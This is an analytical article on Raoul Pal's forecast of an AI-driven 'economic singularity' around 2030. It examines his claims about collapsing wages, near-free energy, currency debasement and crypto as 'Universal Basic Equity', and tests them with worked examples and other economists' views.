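# Raoul Pal on the "economic singularity" and AI-driven job loss

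## What does Raoul Pal mean by an "economic singularity", and when is it supposed to happen?

The "economic singularity" is a forecast by Raoul Pal, a macro investor and financial publisher. He expects AI, robots and cheap energy to change the economy so much by about 2030 that the ideas economists, investors and business owners now rely on will no longer apply. He also expects the value of human labor to fall steeply, and urges people to build up wealth before then. The phrase is older than Pal's use of it, and other writers mean something different by it.

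Raoul Pal is a macro investor, someone who bets on movements in whole economies, such as growth, interest rates and currencies. *The Investing & Crypto Expert* (2024), an episode of Steven Bartlett's podcast The Diary Of A CEO, introduces him as a former head of European hedge fund sales at Goldman Sachs. Since 2005 he has published Global Macro Investor, a research letter for hedge funds and the offices that manage rich families' money. He later co-founded the media company Real Vision, where he is still chief executive, and in 2021 he co-founded a digital-asset investment firm. According to the publisher Harriman House, his interviews have had more than 100 million views. He and the technology writer David Mattin also run the Exponentialist, a paid research service about what Pal calls the Exponential Age, the present period in which AI, robotics, energy technology and crypto supposedly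 advance together at accelerating rates.

Pal defined an economic singularity as "a point beyond which traditional economic frameworks will no longer be applicable" in his 2024 LinkedIn article *The Economic Singularity*. He does not list the frameworks, but his examples suggest that they include the ways economists think about growth, analysts value investments, and companies develop products and raise money. He denies that the scenario is apocalyptic, and says it will bring great opportunities for people who adapt and serious risks for those who don't.

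Pal names three forces behind the change and gives AI the largest role. In 2024 he compared AI to a person with an IQ of 100 across many subjects, and expected it to pass human intelligence "by orders of magnitude" within a few years. A listener's detailed notes on Pal's podcast, Gav.notes' *The Economic Singularity will Change Everything in 2030. Are you prepared?*, list projected IQ scores of 400, 1,000 and beyond. IQ is a poor measure for this because a score shows where someone ranks among other people, with 100 as the average and about two thirds of people between 85 and 115. A score of 1,000 therefore has no defined meaning.

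Put more plainly, Pal claims that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive before 2030. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across the full range of cognitive work or, more loosely, in the words of a World Economic Forum podcast, AI that is "smarter than humans at just about everything". Pal also expects a great deal from AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In the podcast that Gav.notes summarized, agents build a company's website and plan its marketing, much as hired professionals would.

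Pal expects robots to extend the change to physical work. Humanoid machines that can switch between tasks would enter industries where employers have so far had no substitute for people. The remaining force is energy, where Pal thinks solar, geothermal and nuclear power will bring the cost of electricity close to zero. That would raise productivity and let AI use more computing power.

By March 2026 Pal, in *The Exponentialist*, the sales page for the research service, was using a more dramatic definition: a convergence of technologies and trends that leads to "the total destruction of the GDP equation". GDP, or gross domestic product, is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. The equation appears in Real Vision's *The Game of Investing, Vol. 33*:

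GDP growth = population growth + productivity growth + debt growth

Pal worries that populations in rich countries are aging and will shrink, and that since 2008 new debt has mostly gone to servicing old debt. According to Gav.notes, he says the US trend growth rate has fallen from roughly 4% to 1.75%. In his account, robots and AI then add an unlimited supply of workers whose productivity also grows without limit. With infinite inputs, the formula no longer produces a usable forecast.

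Part of that equation, however, holds whatever machines do. Output equals the number of people times output per person, so its growth rate is very nearly the sum of their growth rates. A country full of robots would have enormous output per person. Debt growth is Pal's addition, and the relationship holds without it. AI could make it less reliable to forecast growth from slow-moving facts such as birth rates, but that is a much more modest claim than "total destruction".

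### Whose phrase, and which singularity?

Real Vision's *You have 5 years to make as much money as possible*, a sign-up page for a free guide, says that Pal "created the concept". This is wrong, at least about the name. Chace (2025), writing in Forbes, reports having coined the term "economic singularity" a decade earlier, which would be about nine years before Pal's LinkedIn article. Zhou (2026), in the newsletter piece *The Economic Singularity*, instead credits the idea to the American political scientist Steven Hill, who used it in writing about Uber and gig work, and reports that the Chinese economist Cai Fang has recently taken it up.

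In mathematics, a singularity is a point where the normal rules stop working. Chace traces the term's use in human affairs to the computing pioneer John von Neumann in the 1950s. Chace credits its popularity to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who applied it to the arrival of AI that surpasses human intelligence. Chace's economic singularity is the point when almost nobody can find paid work because machines do it all. Chace thinks this decade is too soon, because human inertia slows automation, and calls 2040 "a very reasonable possibility".

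In Chace's version, the singularity has happened when most adults who want paid work cannot get it. That would be unmistakable, since governments count employment every month, but the warning signs would be poor. Chace argues that displaced workers will move into jobs that only humans can do for as long as any remain, so employment will stay high until machines master the last of those jobs, then collapse quickly. Full employment in 2026 would therefore not be evidence against Chace.

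It is harder to tell whether Pal's version has happened, because it concerns the failure of frameworks, and people can disagree about whether a framework has failed. Economists have long argued over how to measure output and value companies. Some people could call a bad year for forecasters in 2030 a singularity, while a defender of the old methods could say that those methods still explain much stranger events.

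Economists who study very fast growth use "singularity" more strictly. Phil Trammell, an economist at Stanford University, distinguishes several degrees of acceleration in the interview *Phil Trammell on economic growth under transformative AI*. The growth rate could jump once, say from 2% a year to 40%, and stay there. It could instead keep rising without limit over a century or more. The most radical case is a true singularity, in which output appears to approach infinity in a finite time.

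The simplest equation with this property makes the growth rate proportional to output: dY/dt = aY², where Y is output and a is a constant. Its solution is Y = 1/(a(T − t)), which becomes infinite at the date T. The growth rate is 1/(T − t), so growth is 2% a year when the singularity is 50 years away, 10% when it is ten years away and 25% when it is four years away. Other equations in the same family give other figures, and no real economy could reach infinite output. Still, anyone who predicted such a singularity in 2030 would also be predicting that growth is already speeding up, which statisticians could check.

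Pal talks of infinite productivity but has not committed to any such curve, which would be hard to measure anyway. When a researcher asks in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* how anyone would detect the economic singularity, Trammell calls the question "a big one", and says elsewhere in the conversation that real GDP "is not a quantity". Real GDP is an index that statisticians build from changes in prices and purchases, and it becomes harder to interpret when many of the goods are new.

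### The countdown to 2030

In October 2026 Pal told followers on X that there were "maybe four years" before the world stops working as it does now. Wilkins (2026), in *Investor Says We're Rapidly Approaching the Point At Which Economic Systems Collapse*, reported the post for the news site Futurism. Pal complained that wages have lagged behind the cost of living for years and that governments debase the currency to fund their spending. The new problem, he said, is that AI, robotics, energy technology and crypto move too fast for the old systems to keep up. He predicted that people will be unable to trust what they see or hear, and that even the idea of running a business will lose its present meaning. Wilkins called the post "nakedly self-promotional" because it came with a podcast clip and a link to buy Pal's book.

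Pal had been giving similar deadlines for more than two years. They do not go back to the start of Pal's warnings about AI, however. In March 2023 Pal discussed the economic threat from AI on Tom Bilyeu's program Impact Theory, in an episode called *AI REVOLUTION* (2023). The quotations that the program published with it contain no date, and the singularity they mention is the "potential for mankind and machines to merge", a question about who ends up controlling whom. By May 2024 Pal was using "Economic Singularity" to sell the Exponentialist, and the term now had a deadline attached. The main countdowns since then are these:

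| Date | Source | Time left | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Pal, Exponentialist sales page | "6 years" | 2030, stated |
| 2024 | Pal, LinkedIn article | "six years" | 2030, stated |
| November 2024 | The Diary Of A CEO, episode title | "6 years" | late 2030, implied |
| December 2025 | Real Vision, sign-up page | "5 years" | 2030, stated |
| March 2026 | Pal, Exponentialist sales page | "4 years" | 2030, stated |
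| October 2026 | Wilkins, quoting Pal's post on X | "maybe four years" | late 2030, implied |

Pal has kept the date at about 2030. The two Exponentialist pages show this most clearly, because much of their text is the same. In May 2024 Pal expected AGI models to keep "accelerating in power and collapsing in costs" over the next six years, and in March 2026 over the next four. Both versions say "until 2030". This consistency counts in Pal's favor, since many forecasters of upheaval push their dates back as they approach. But Pal also didn't revise the date in either direction after nearly two years of rapid progress in AI. In April 2026 Pal posted that the singularity was "coming faster than people think", according to Live Bitcoin News' *Why Crypto Might Be the Last Wealth Move You Ever Need*, but six months later Pal's estimate was still about 2030.

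Real Vision's marketing is less precise about the timing. Its "5 years" page also promises a guide to "the next six years", and another sign-up page, *This Shift Will Decide Your Freedom*, was still advertising a five-year roadmap in March 2026, so these numbers are approximate. It is also unclear whether the singularity is a single point. The description of *The Last Economy*, an episode of the podcast Raoul Pal: The Journey Man that Pal recorded in October 2025 with the AI entrepreneur Emad Mostaque, says AI is already "triggering" it.

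### What would people see in 2030?

Pal has said that the changes will be the largest humanity has ever experienced, according to Digital Money Box's *Crypto Guru Warns*, but he has said much less about what they will be. This is partly deliberate. In an interview in Truflation's *Raoul Pal*, he told the head of the data company that people should make money for six years "because you have no understanding of what the world is going to look like" afterward. He is predicting that people can't know what comes next, which is compatible with almost any outcome.

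A few of Pal's expectations are firmer. The easiest to test is about initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells its shares on a stock exchange. The LinkedIn article says that IPOs "will no longer be viable" and that faster methods, like the 2017 sales of new crypto tokens, will have to replace them. If companies are still listing their shares in the ordinary way in 2031, Pal will have been wrong about that. The Exponentialist page says that "normal" businesses cannot survive in an economy with AGI and that the greatest transfer of wealth in history "will be complete" by 2030. The prediction of cheap AGI by 2030 can also be checked, if people can agree on what qualifies.

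Pal sets no thresholds for his other expectations. He expects economies to grow at "rates previously unimaginable" but gives no rate, and he expects near-zero energy costs but gives no price. None of his dated statements specifies a level of unemployment, a fall in wages or a value for the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers. These omissions matter because his warning is alarming largely due to the prospect of people losing their livelihoods.

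Some details point to a slower change for workers than the slogans suggest. According to Gav.notes, Pal puts robots in the home "a decade or more away", well past 2030. The LinkedIn article predicts that travel, healthcare and personal services will keep their value because customers want contact with other people. Such an economy would still have many human jobs and would not meet Chace's definition. Pal's later language is bleaker. In the April 2026 post, he asks how humans will make money in a world that "doesn't really need them anymore".

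### The Everything Code

Pal's first book, *The Everything Code*, came out on 3 November 2026, days after the post on X. Pan Macmillan's page for the book presents it as a guide to a broken economic system in which wages stagnate while asset prices rise. The title refers to a framework that Pal had been presenting in videos for several years, which explains economic cycles by how governments and other borrowers need to refinance their debts. In the synopsis, the publisher calls technology and crypto "life rafts" and promises to help readers thrive in the Exponential Age, but mentions neither the economic singularity nor 2030.

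An AI tool produced much of the book's text. Pal wanted a book but had no time to write one, according to Pan Macmillan's *Macro analyst Raoul Pal and Harriman House announce "human originated, AI-facilitated" book*. So Harriman House, a Pan Macmillan imprint, worked with its sister company CHAPTR to build Weave, an application that drew on Pal's own writings, speeches and frameworks. Editors then shaped and corrected the result, and the publisher used both automated fact-checking and human review. The cover labels the book "human-originated, AI-facilitated", and an author's note describes the process. The Bookseller's *Harriman House claims trade publishing first with 'AI-facilitated' Raoul Pal book* reported in August 2026 that Harriman House claimed the book as a first for trade publishing.

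Pal described the book's source material as a "large body of already published content", so the book is best read as a collection of his existing views. Neither its publication in late 2026 nor the endorsements on the publisher's page add independent support for the 2030 date. One of the four endorsements is from Mostaque, who was a guest on Pal's podcast the year before, and another, by the investor Dan Tapiero, praises Global Macro Investor without mentioning the book.

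## Why does Pal expect the value of human work to collapse?

Pal's argument starts with a shortage of workers, which is also why his growth equation includes debt. *URGENT* (2025), an episode of Pal's podcast The Journey Man with Julien Bittel, head of macro research at Global Macro Investor, compared labor force participation with government debt. Pal and Bittel say borrowing offsets the growth a country loses as its people retire.

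AI and robots would end the shortage. According to Gav.notes, Pal used China as an example in his 2024 podcast. The country's huge workforce lifted growth when it entered the world market, and machines would be a far larger addition. On the Exponentialist sales page, Pal calls AIs "infinite knowledge workers" and sums up the argument as "Robots + AI = Infinite Population and Productivity Growth".

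This explains why output might soar, but not why wages would fall. When ten million people join an economy, they buy food, rent homes and hire builders, so they create work as well as compete for it. Pal needs a reason why machines would be different, and the clearest one is in *The Universal Code*, an essay online by February 2026. The Substack copy has no byline, but it is almost certainly Pal's, because it presents the Everything Code and the economic singularity in the first person, as parts of the writer's own framework. Live Bitcoin News' *Five Months to Change Everything* reported that Pal later promoted the Universal Code on X.

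The essay calls agents and robots "the new demographics". They never retire or vote, and they "do not meaningfully consume in the human sense", so they would add to the supply of labor without adding much demand for it. But the machines' owners will receive the income, and demand for human work will rise if they spend it on restaurants, nurses and holidays, though it may not if they spend it on more machines. In Gav.notes' summary, Pal fears that the gains could go to superpowers, large corporations and autonomous agents instead of ordinary people.

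### Which jobs does Pal think will go?

In the 2024 LinkedIn article, Pal expected AI to outperform people in "virtually every field, from law and medicine to creative design and financial analysis". Gav.notes adds retail and accounting. Summify's *We Only Have 6 Years Until Everything Changes!* also mentions driving, but it is an automated summary of Pal's interview on The Diary Of A CEO, so his exact words are uncertain.

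Pal thinks travel, healthcare and personal services will keep their value, and he expects communities to matter more as a source of belonging and purpose. McDonald (2024), in *AI and Crypto Revolution Is Coming, Says Raoul Pal*, reports that in the Diary Of A CEO interview he advised young people to go into "human-centric" work such as eco-tourism, or into the AI industry itself. *The Universal Code* adds sport, culture, ritual and exploration.

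Pal lists medicine among the threatened fields and healthcare among the safe ones. Both could be right if machines diagnose patients while people examine, treat and comfort them, but Pal doesn't explain how he separates the two fields. If lawyers, accountants and designers all retrain for safe fields, as tour guides and carers, they will push down pay there unless customers want far more of those services.

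Some of the activities on the list are not jobs. People value friends, choirs and football teams without paying most of the participants. *The Universal Code* predicts that "participation" will replace work, and that the economy will fade into the background of daily life. So Pal can consistently believe both that people will still matter to one another and that few will earn a living from such activities.

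### How low would wages go?

Pal's statements about near-zero prices concern knowledge and software. He does not appear to have said that human labor or thinking will cost almost nothing. In a 2024 video quoted by The Informer Post, he called AI "basically infinite human knowledge", and Gav.notes reports that he predicted the value of knowledge will fall to near zero. McDonald reports a comparison with water. *The Universal Code* predicts that the cost of software "goes to zero".

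Pal's prediction about wages depends on AI agents applying knowledge as well as supplying it. Free knowledge alone would not necessarily make human work worthless. Libraries have offered medical textbooks to anyone for generations, but patients still pay doctors to apply what is in them.

The essay comes closest to a direct statement about pay, describing labor as "priced against a benchmark it cannot meet" and predicting that "the pricing mechanism for human effort breaks". On this view, societies used wages to share out income while labor was scarce, and wages will stop doing this reliably once labor is no longer scarce. Retraining would not help much, because AI would have surpassed what any person can learn. Like Pal's forecasts for specific dates, the essay gives no figure for wages.

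Pal separately complains that debasement erodes pay. "That part isn't new," he wrote in the October 2026 post that Wilkins reported. Stagnant wages before AI could support that complaint, but they would not be evidence that machines are making labor worthless.

### Intelligence per unit of energy

*The Universal Code* uses energy efficiency as its benchmark. The essay's "First Law" holds that the universe evolves to maximize "intelligence output per unit of energy", where intelligence means information that helps a system model the world and respond to it. Life supposedly does this better than chemistry, civilization better than biology, and AI better than civilization. The essay argues that markets send money to whatever is most efficient, and that people lose because brains can't match machines.

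Intelligence in this sense has no unit, so nobody can measure the ratio or test the law. Wages also don't follow energy use. Someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day runs on about 100 watts, and so uses about one kilowatt-hour in ten hours of work. That much electricity might cost 15 cents, while ten hours of a professional's time can cost hundreds of dollars. An employer would switch to an AI system that used ten times as much energy if the total bill were lower. Pal's prediction about wages could therefore be right even if he is wrong about efficiency.

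The essay also weakens the case for a deadline. It says the laws describe a direction but don't guarantee outcomes "on human timescales", and that the economic singularity "is not a prediction". Pal must therefore base his countdown to 2030 on something else, presumably the recent speed of AI progress.

In May 2026 Pal applied the framework to government policy. According to CryptoNewsLive's *Raoul Pal Says AI Is No Longer a Tech Story* (2026), he argued that the financial system was reorganizing around investment in AI. He said he would be wrong if the dollar index and the ten-year bond yield rose above recent highs and stayed there. Setting such a test is good practice, but he has not set one for wages.

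### Emad Mostaque's stronger claim

Emad Mostaque, the co-founder of the AI company Stability AI, goes further than Pal. In September 2025 he told Tom Bilyeu, in the Impact Theory interview *Why GDP & Capitalism Is Obsolete in an AI World*, that the value of human cognitive labor "actually goes negative". He argued that people will be "the weakest member of the team" because AI systems can think for as long as they need, multiply, and check one another's work. He wrote in his launch post for *The Last Economy*, his book on the subject, that cognitive labor "becomes a liability" within about a thousand days, which would be around the middle of 2028.

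Pal interviewed Mostaque twice in 2025. The notes for *Emad Mostaque* (2025), which was recorded in February, list finance, geopolitics and the concept of money among the topics. The notes for the October episode of Raoul Pal: The Journey Man add a possible "deflationary shock". Neither set of notes mentions labor having negative value, and there is no good reason to credit Pal with the claim.

Mostaque's reasoning has a gap. Even the weakest of five furniture movers helps the team by carrying boxes. A worker's contribution turns negative only when mistakes or delays cost more than the work is worth, as with a manager who insists on approving every step of a process that machines run faster and more accurately. Such cases could become common in offices, but the employer would then take the manager out of the process, and the manager could look for work elsewhere. Nobody has to accept a negative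 wage, so the claim applies only to certain roles in certain teams and doesn't show that a person has nothing useful to do.

### A worked example

How far the value of human work falls depends on whether AI can do all of a job or only most of it. Suppose an analyst earns $60 an hour and takes 10 hours to write a report, so the report costs $600. If an AI agent can write an equally good report alone for $20, no employer will pay more than $20 for the analyst's version, which is $2 an hour. Higher demand for reports won't raise that rate as long as employers can run more agents at the same price.

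Suppose instead that the agent can do 80% of the work for $16, and a person must spend two hours on the rest. Each report then costs $136 and takes a fifth of the human time it used to, so total human hours fall unless customers buy at least five times as many reports.

Whether they would depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If the price falls in line with the cost and the elasticity is constant, it must be about 1.08:

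ln 5 ÷ ln(600 ÷ 136) ≈ 1.08

At an elasticity of 0.5, customers would buy only about twice as many reports, and human hours would fall by 58%. At an elasticity of 2, they would buy 19 times as many and hours would nearly quadruple. The required elasticity rises as the agent takes over more of the job:

| Share of the work done by AI | Cost of a report | Sales needed to keep human hours steady | Elasticity needed |
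|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $310 | 2 times as many | 1.05 |
| 80% | $136 | 5 times as many | 1.08 |
| 95% | $49 | 20 times as many | 1.20 |
| 99% | $25.80 | 100 times as many | 1.46 |
| 100% | $20 | No number is enough | None is enough |

Working hours could therefore stay high through a great deal of automation and then collapse at the end, much as Chace predicts for employment as a whole.

The table assumes the wage stays at $60, but it might not. A client who was willing to pay $600 for the report could in principle pay $584 for the two human hours, or $292 an hour. Pay could rise a lot if few people can do that part of the job, but if almost anyone can, competition will push it down, even though the work is still essential.

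### Whole jobs or parts of jobs?

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, takes seriously the possibility that AI will replace labor in general. In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said that about two thirds of output now goes to pay for labor, and that AI "promises to be a substitute for that labor". He compared the coming change to the Industrial Revolution, which moved the economy from depending mainly on land to depending mainly on labor. Land remained useful but was no longer the main source of income. The comparison is worrying for workers because most have little income besides their wages.

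Wages can still rise when labor's share of output falls. If output per person grew tenfold while labor's share fell from two thirds to one third, average pay would be five times as high. Pay falls only if the share shrinks faster than output per person grows. This can happen when machines are perfect substitutes for workers, because the cost of the machine then caps the wage, as it does for the analyst at $2 an hour.

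Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, doubts that AI will replace most jobs outright. In *The Work AI Cannot Reach*, a July 2026 William Blair podcast, he argued that the most valuable work combines cognitive, relational and physical tasks, a combination that is hard to automate. A doctor who interprets a scan may also have to examine the patient and persuade them to accept treatment. When AI speeds up the scan, the other tasks become the bottleneck. The doctor is then like the analyst with two hours left, and may see more patients instead of losing the job.

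The dispute is partly about how long the bottlenecks will last. Pal expects humanoid robots to take over the physical tasks, and if AI also became good at the relational ones, Garicano's combinations would offer little protection. Customers might still prefer a person, but their tastes could change. But a model that passes every laboratory test may still lack legal permission, access to a company's records or the trust of its customers. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, argued in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no laboratory milestone will "suddenly put us all out of work". He nevertheless expects future jobs to be radically different and takes seriously the possibility that AI will improve itself.

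In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) expect AI to change the value of human expertise. They consider scenarios from gradual automation to the complete obsolescence of human labor without choosing between them, and they think it is very hard to know which occupations will thrive. Uncertainty is a more reasonable response to Pal's list of jobs than confidence or dismissal, because law and medicine each contain hundreds of tasks that AI may master at different times.

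According to The Informer Post, Pal expects AI to make goods and services much cheaper. The analyst on $2 an hour could still buy one report with ten hours' pay, as before. But rent wouldn't fall in the same way, because AI can't make more land in the center of a city. A low wage would therefore hurt a household more if a larger share of its spending went on things that machines don't make cheaper.

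### Will energy be almost free?

Pal's 2024 argument includes electricity with a marginal cost near zero, meaning that one more unit would cost almost nothing to produce. Solar power is already close to this once the panels are installed, because sunlight is free. But customers also have to pay for the panels, batteries, power lines and backup plants, so their bills can stay high even when the marginal cost is near zero.

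Energy was not heading toward zero cost in late 2026. The International Energy Agency published its annual outlook in November amid what *Is the Energy Crisis Accelerating the Clean Energy Transition?* (Boshell, 2026) calls an unprecedented global energy crisis. The crisis is speeding up the move to clean electricity in some countries and encouraging others to rely more on fossil fuels. Pal's position had shifted by then. According to CryptoNewsLive, in the May 2026 post he treated cheap energy as a requirement for the AI build-out and hoped that oil would fall from $120 a barrel to $70.

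The IEA's *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026) is based on the policies governments have announced. In that scenario, data centers double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase. Grid connection delays and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment hold growth back. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can support, and developers will not build all of them.

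These limits weaken the claim of "infinite" workers, but AI could still undercut people on price without free electricity. If the agent in the example used 10 kilowatt-hours, power at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour would make up $1.50 of its $20 price. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the most the analyst could charge from $2.00 an hour to $2.15.

A shortage of chips and grid connections would protect wages more than expensive power would, because employers would have to bid against each other for agents. An agent that cost $20 to run but could earn $200 on another task would cost the analyst's employer $200, so the analyst could charge up to $20 an hour.

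By the IEA's figures, the extra electricity for AI by 2030 could still power a very large machine workforce. If each AI worker drew one kilowatt around the clock, that electricity would power about 44 million of them. They would work as many hours as nearly 200 million full-time employees, compared with more than three billion workers worldwide. A single AI chip can serve many agents at once, so the real number of AI workers could be many times higher.

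## What does Pal think people and governments should do?

Pal urges people to move their savings out of cash and into assets, above all crypto tokens. He thinks governments are weakening the currency now and will be too slow to support people once wages collapse, so his plan gives them one main task, which is to tax the electricity that data centers use.

### Debasement and the 11% hurdle

Pal's case against cash starts with government debt, which he blames on aging populations and slow growth. As Gav.notes summarizes it, governments need low interest rates to keep refinancing that debt, and central banks help by creating money. This lowers the value of each unit of currency, which makes the debt easier to repay at the expense of anyone holding cash. Pal calls this loss of value debasement.

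He and Bittel say governments and central banks are increasing liquidity, roughly the money available to the financial system, by about 8% a year. They use that as the rate of debasement and add about 3% for inflation. They call the resulting 11% a hurdle rate, the return that savings must earn before their owner gets richer.

Suppose someone keeps $10,000 in cash for six years and earns no interest. If money loses value at a yearly rate r, the cash will buy what 10,000 ÷ (1 + r)⁶ dollars buy today:

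| Yearly rate | Purchasing power after six years |
|---|---|
| 3% (inflation alone) | about $8,375 |
| 8% (debasement alone) | about $6,300 |
| 11% (both added) | about $5,350 |

The choice of rate also affects which investments look good enough. US shares have returned about 10% a year over the long run, so an index fund tracking them would beat a rate of 8% but not one of 11%. In Blockworks' *The Only Assets That Beat Fiat Debasement*, however, Pal and Bittel argue that only technology shares and crypto have beaten even 8%, while gold has matched it. According to a summary of their 2025 episode of The Journey Man, they concluded that diversification is dead and that investors should concentrate on a few assets.

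### Does the 11% count the same loss twice?

In an interview covered in Solana Compass' *How Bitcoin Hedges Against Currency Debasement*, Pal separated rising prices, which he said usually come from supply or demand, from debasement, "where your purchasing power goes down". But purchasing power goes down because prices go up, so on that definition inflation and debasement are the same loss for someone who wants to know what their cash will buy.

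A standard identity in economics shows how 8% money growth and 3% inflation fit together:

money growth + growth in the speed of spending = inflation + growth in real output

If money grows by 8%, output grows by 2% and each dollar changes hands 3% less often, inflation is 3%. That 3% is already part of the 8%, so adding it to the 8% would count it twice.

Pal and Bittel add the rates because, they say, "inflation is not the same as debasement". They have a point if they mean that much of the effect of new money doesn't show up in consumer prices. The hedge fund investor Ray Dalio, quoted in GZERO Media's *Why "cheap money" is worrying billionaire US investor Ray Dalio*, says that when money and credit grow too fast, the prices of financial assets rise along with those of goods and services. The two sets of prices can rise by very different amounts. Economic Principles' *How Countries Go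 Broke Part 2* reports that holders of Japanese government bonds had lost 60% against gold since the start of 2013, but only 6% in what they could buy at home.

Those figures measure different things, however, and shouldn't be added to get a loss of 66%. A couple saving for a house whose price rises 8% a year need a return of 8%, because the price in dollars already includes general inflation. They would need about 11% only if house prices rose 8 percentage points a year faster than consumer prices. Pal and Bittel's 8% is the growth of liquidity in dollars, not adjusted for inflation, so it doesn't justify an 11% hurdle. A fairer hurdle is about 3% for people who want to keep up with the cost of living, and perhaps 8% for people who want to keep their share of a growing amount of money.

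Pal's forecast about AI is also hard to reconcile with his forecast about money. He thinks governments debase currencies because growth is too slow, but he expects AI to make growth explode. The asset manager VanEck argues in *Understanding Debasement and Its Portfolio Implications* that lasting productivity gains from AI could lower inflation, make debts easier to bear and steady the currency. People would then have less reason to hold alternatives to money. If Pal is right about AI, he needs another reason to own tokens, and his is that AI agents will use them.

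### Universal Basic Equity

In a post on X on 27 April 2026, Pal called universal basic income (UBI) a 20th-century solution and proposed Universal Basic Equity instead. According to Live Bitcoin News, he argued that UBI depends on states taxing an AI economy that they can't effectively monitor. Under his alternative, people would buy layer-1 tokens, the native currencies of base blockchains such as Ethereum and Solana, and so own part of the network that the AI economy supposedly runs on.

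Onomiblock's *Crypto Will Become the World’s First Permissionless Equity System, Says Raoul Pal* quotes the post at length. Token ownership is one of the "four legs of a stool" that Pal thinks will hold up human life after the singularity:

- People own tokens, which gain value as agents and robots use the blockchains.
- People earn money from being human, through attention, culture and community.
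- AI makes goods and services cheaper, so people need less income.
- Governments raise revenue by taxing the electricity that data centers use.

Pal thinks agents will choose blockchains "because nothing else works". Banks settle payments slowly, rules differ between countries, and ordinary payments can't be smaller than a cent. He expects agents to use stablecoins, which their issuers try to keep at a dollar each, for business in dollars, and native tokens for the rest. He sees memecoins, tokens based on jokes and internet fads, as a prototype for how agents will raise money.

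Companies already price AI use in fractions of a cent and bill for the total each month, so it is an exaggeration to say that nothing else works. A blockchain might still suit agents that trade with strangers across borders better, but the stablecoins Pal describes are a way of using dollars. An agent could keep its money in stablecoins and hold only enough of the blockchain's native token to pay transaction fees.

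Pal gave a shorter version in May 2026 at Consensus, a crypto conference in Miami. Coinlive reported that he again preferred Universal Basic Equity, which he defined as holding infrastructure tokens, to UBI. He stressed that ordinary people can buy Bitcoin, Ether and Solana on the same terms as BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. When an interviewer made him choose between Bitcoin and Solana, he picked Solana.

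Real Vision's *Can Crypto Provide Universal Basic Equity?* credits the term "universal basic equity" to Yat Siu, co-founder of the blockchain gaming company Animoca Brands, who used it in an interview with Pal. The page dates from 2024 or earlier, so Pal knew of the idea well before he proposed it as a response to AI.

Pal may once have been friendlier to UBI. Gav.notes' summary of the 2024 podcast mentions "urgent calls for universal basic income" and a need to give people both purpose and money, apparently with approval. It also mentions universal basic equity, which it connects to owning a stake in one's community. A 2021 interview, *The Ultimate Macro Framework with Raoul Pal*, has a chapter whose title includes "Capitalist UBI". A paraphrase and a chapter title are weak evidence, and neither shows that Pal ever backed regular cash payments from the state. He seems to have sympathized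 with UBI's goal before openly rejecting UBI as a way to achieve it.

### The savings plan and the $100 trillion forecast

In the April post, Pal advised people to put 10% of their monthly earnings into crypto for a decade. He suggested Bitcoin for people who want a store of value and a basket of the main layer-1 tokens for those who want a stake in the AI economy. He predicted that the whole crypto market would be worth $100 trillion in six to eight years and called crypto "humanity's pension plan". For comparison, the world's annual economic output is a little more than $100 trillion.

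The market was worth $1.71 trillion on 6 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Gains 11.83% as Crypto Market Value Climbs to $1.71 Trillion* (2026). It would have to grow 58-fold:

(100 ÷ 1.71)^(1/6) − 1 ≈ 97% a year for six years

(100 ÷ 1.71)^(1/8) − 1 ≈ 66% a year for eight years

These rates are based on the period starting again in December. Counting from the date of the post, the market needs to grow by 113% a year if it has about 5.4 years left, or by 73% a year if it has about 7.4.

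The forecast looked less extreme a few months ago. The crypto market passed $3 trillion on 22 September for the first time since January (Daodu, 2026, *The Crypto Market Surpasses $3 Trillion*). It then lost about 43% in eleven weeks. On 6 December, bitcoin traded at about $46,500, down from the record above $126,000 that it reached in October 2025 (The Korea Times, 2026, *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment*).

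AI was one cause of the crash. Bitcoin uses cryptography to prove who owns which coins, and in early December the US National Security Agency warned that AI labs had made discoveries affecting some systems now in use. *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the resulting panic. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the weaknesses they had found "aren't an immediate threat to the public". The crypto exchange Coinbase had already said that earlier research by Anthropic did not break Bitcoin or Ethereum, according to *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026). Prices may recover if developers upgrade the cryptography in time. But Pal recommends tokens as protection against AI's effect on people's incomes, and in this case an advance in AI helped push down token prices while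 most people still had their jobs.

Pal stands to gain if people follow his advice. He sells research, including the Exponentialist at $1,500 a year, and he co-founded a firm that manages crypto investments. Fund managers usually charge a percentage of the money they manage, so new buyers and higher prices would tend to raise the firm's income. On the sales page, Pal admits to being "biased, of course" about the service. The page also advertises a portfolio that beat the Nasdaq "by nearly 2x" from early 2023, but the figures stop in early 2026, before the crash. Someone who believed the forecast would naturally invest and build a business around it, so Pal's financial interests don't refute him, but they are a good reason to check the numbers before buying anything.

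### Could tokens replace a wage?

Consider someone who earns $3,000 a month and puts $300 of it into tokens for four years, roughly the time Pal thinks is left. They pay in $14,400 altogether. How much they end up with depends almost entirely on the growth rate:

| Yearly growth in token prices | Value after four years | Months of former pay |
|---|---|---|
| 11%, Pal's hurdle rate | $17,800 | 6 |
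| 66%, the eight-year path to $100 trillion | $46,000 | 15 |
| 97%, the six-year path | $73,000 | 24 |

If the saver could then live on something else until the market reached $100 trillion, the tokens would be worth about $280,000 on the six-year path or $350,000 on the eight-year one. That would be a real cushion, but the people who need it most would have to sell early. The table also favors Pal's case, because the market's total value can grow when developers issue new tokens, without existing ones becoming more valuable.

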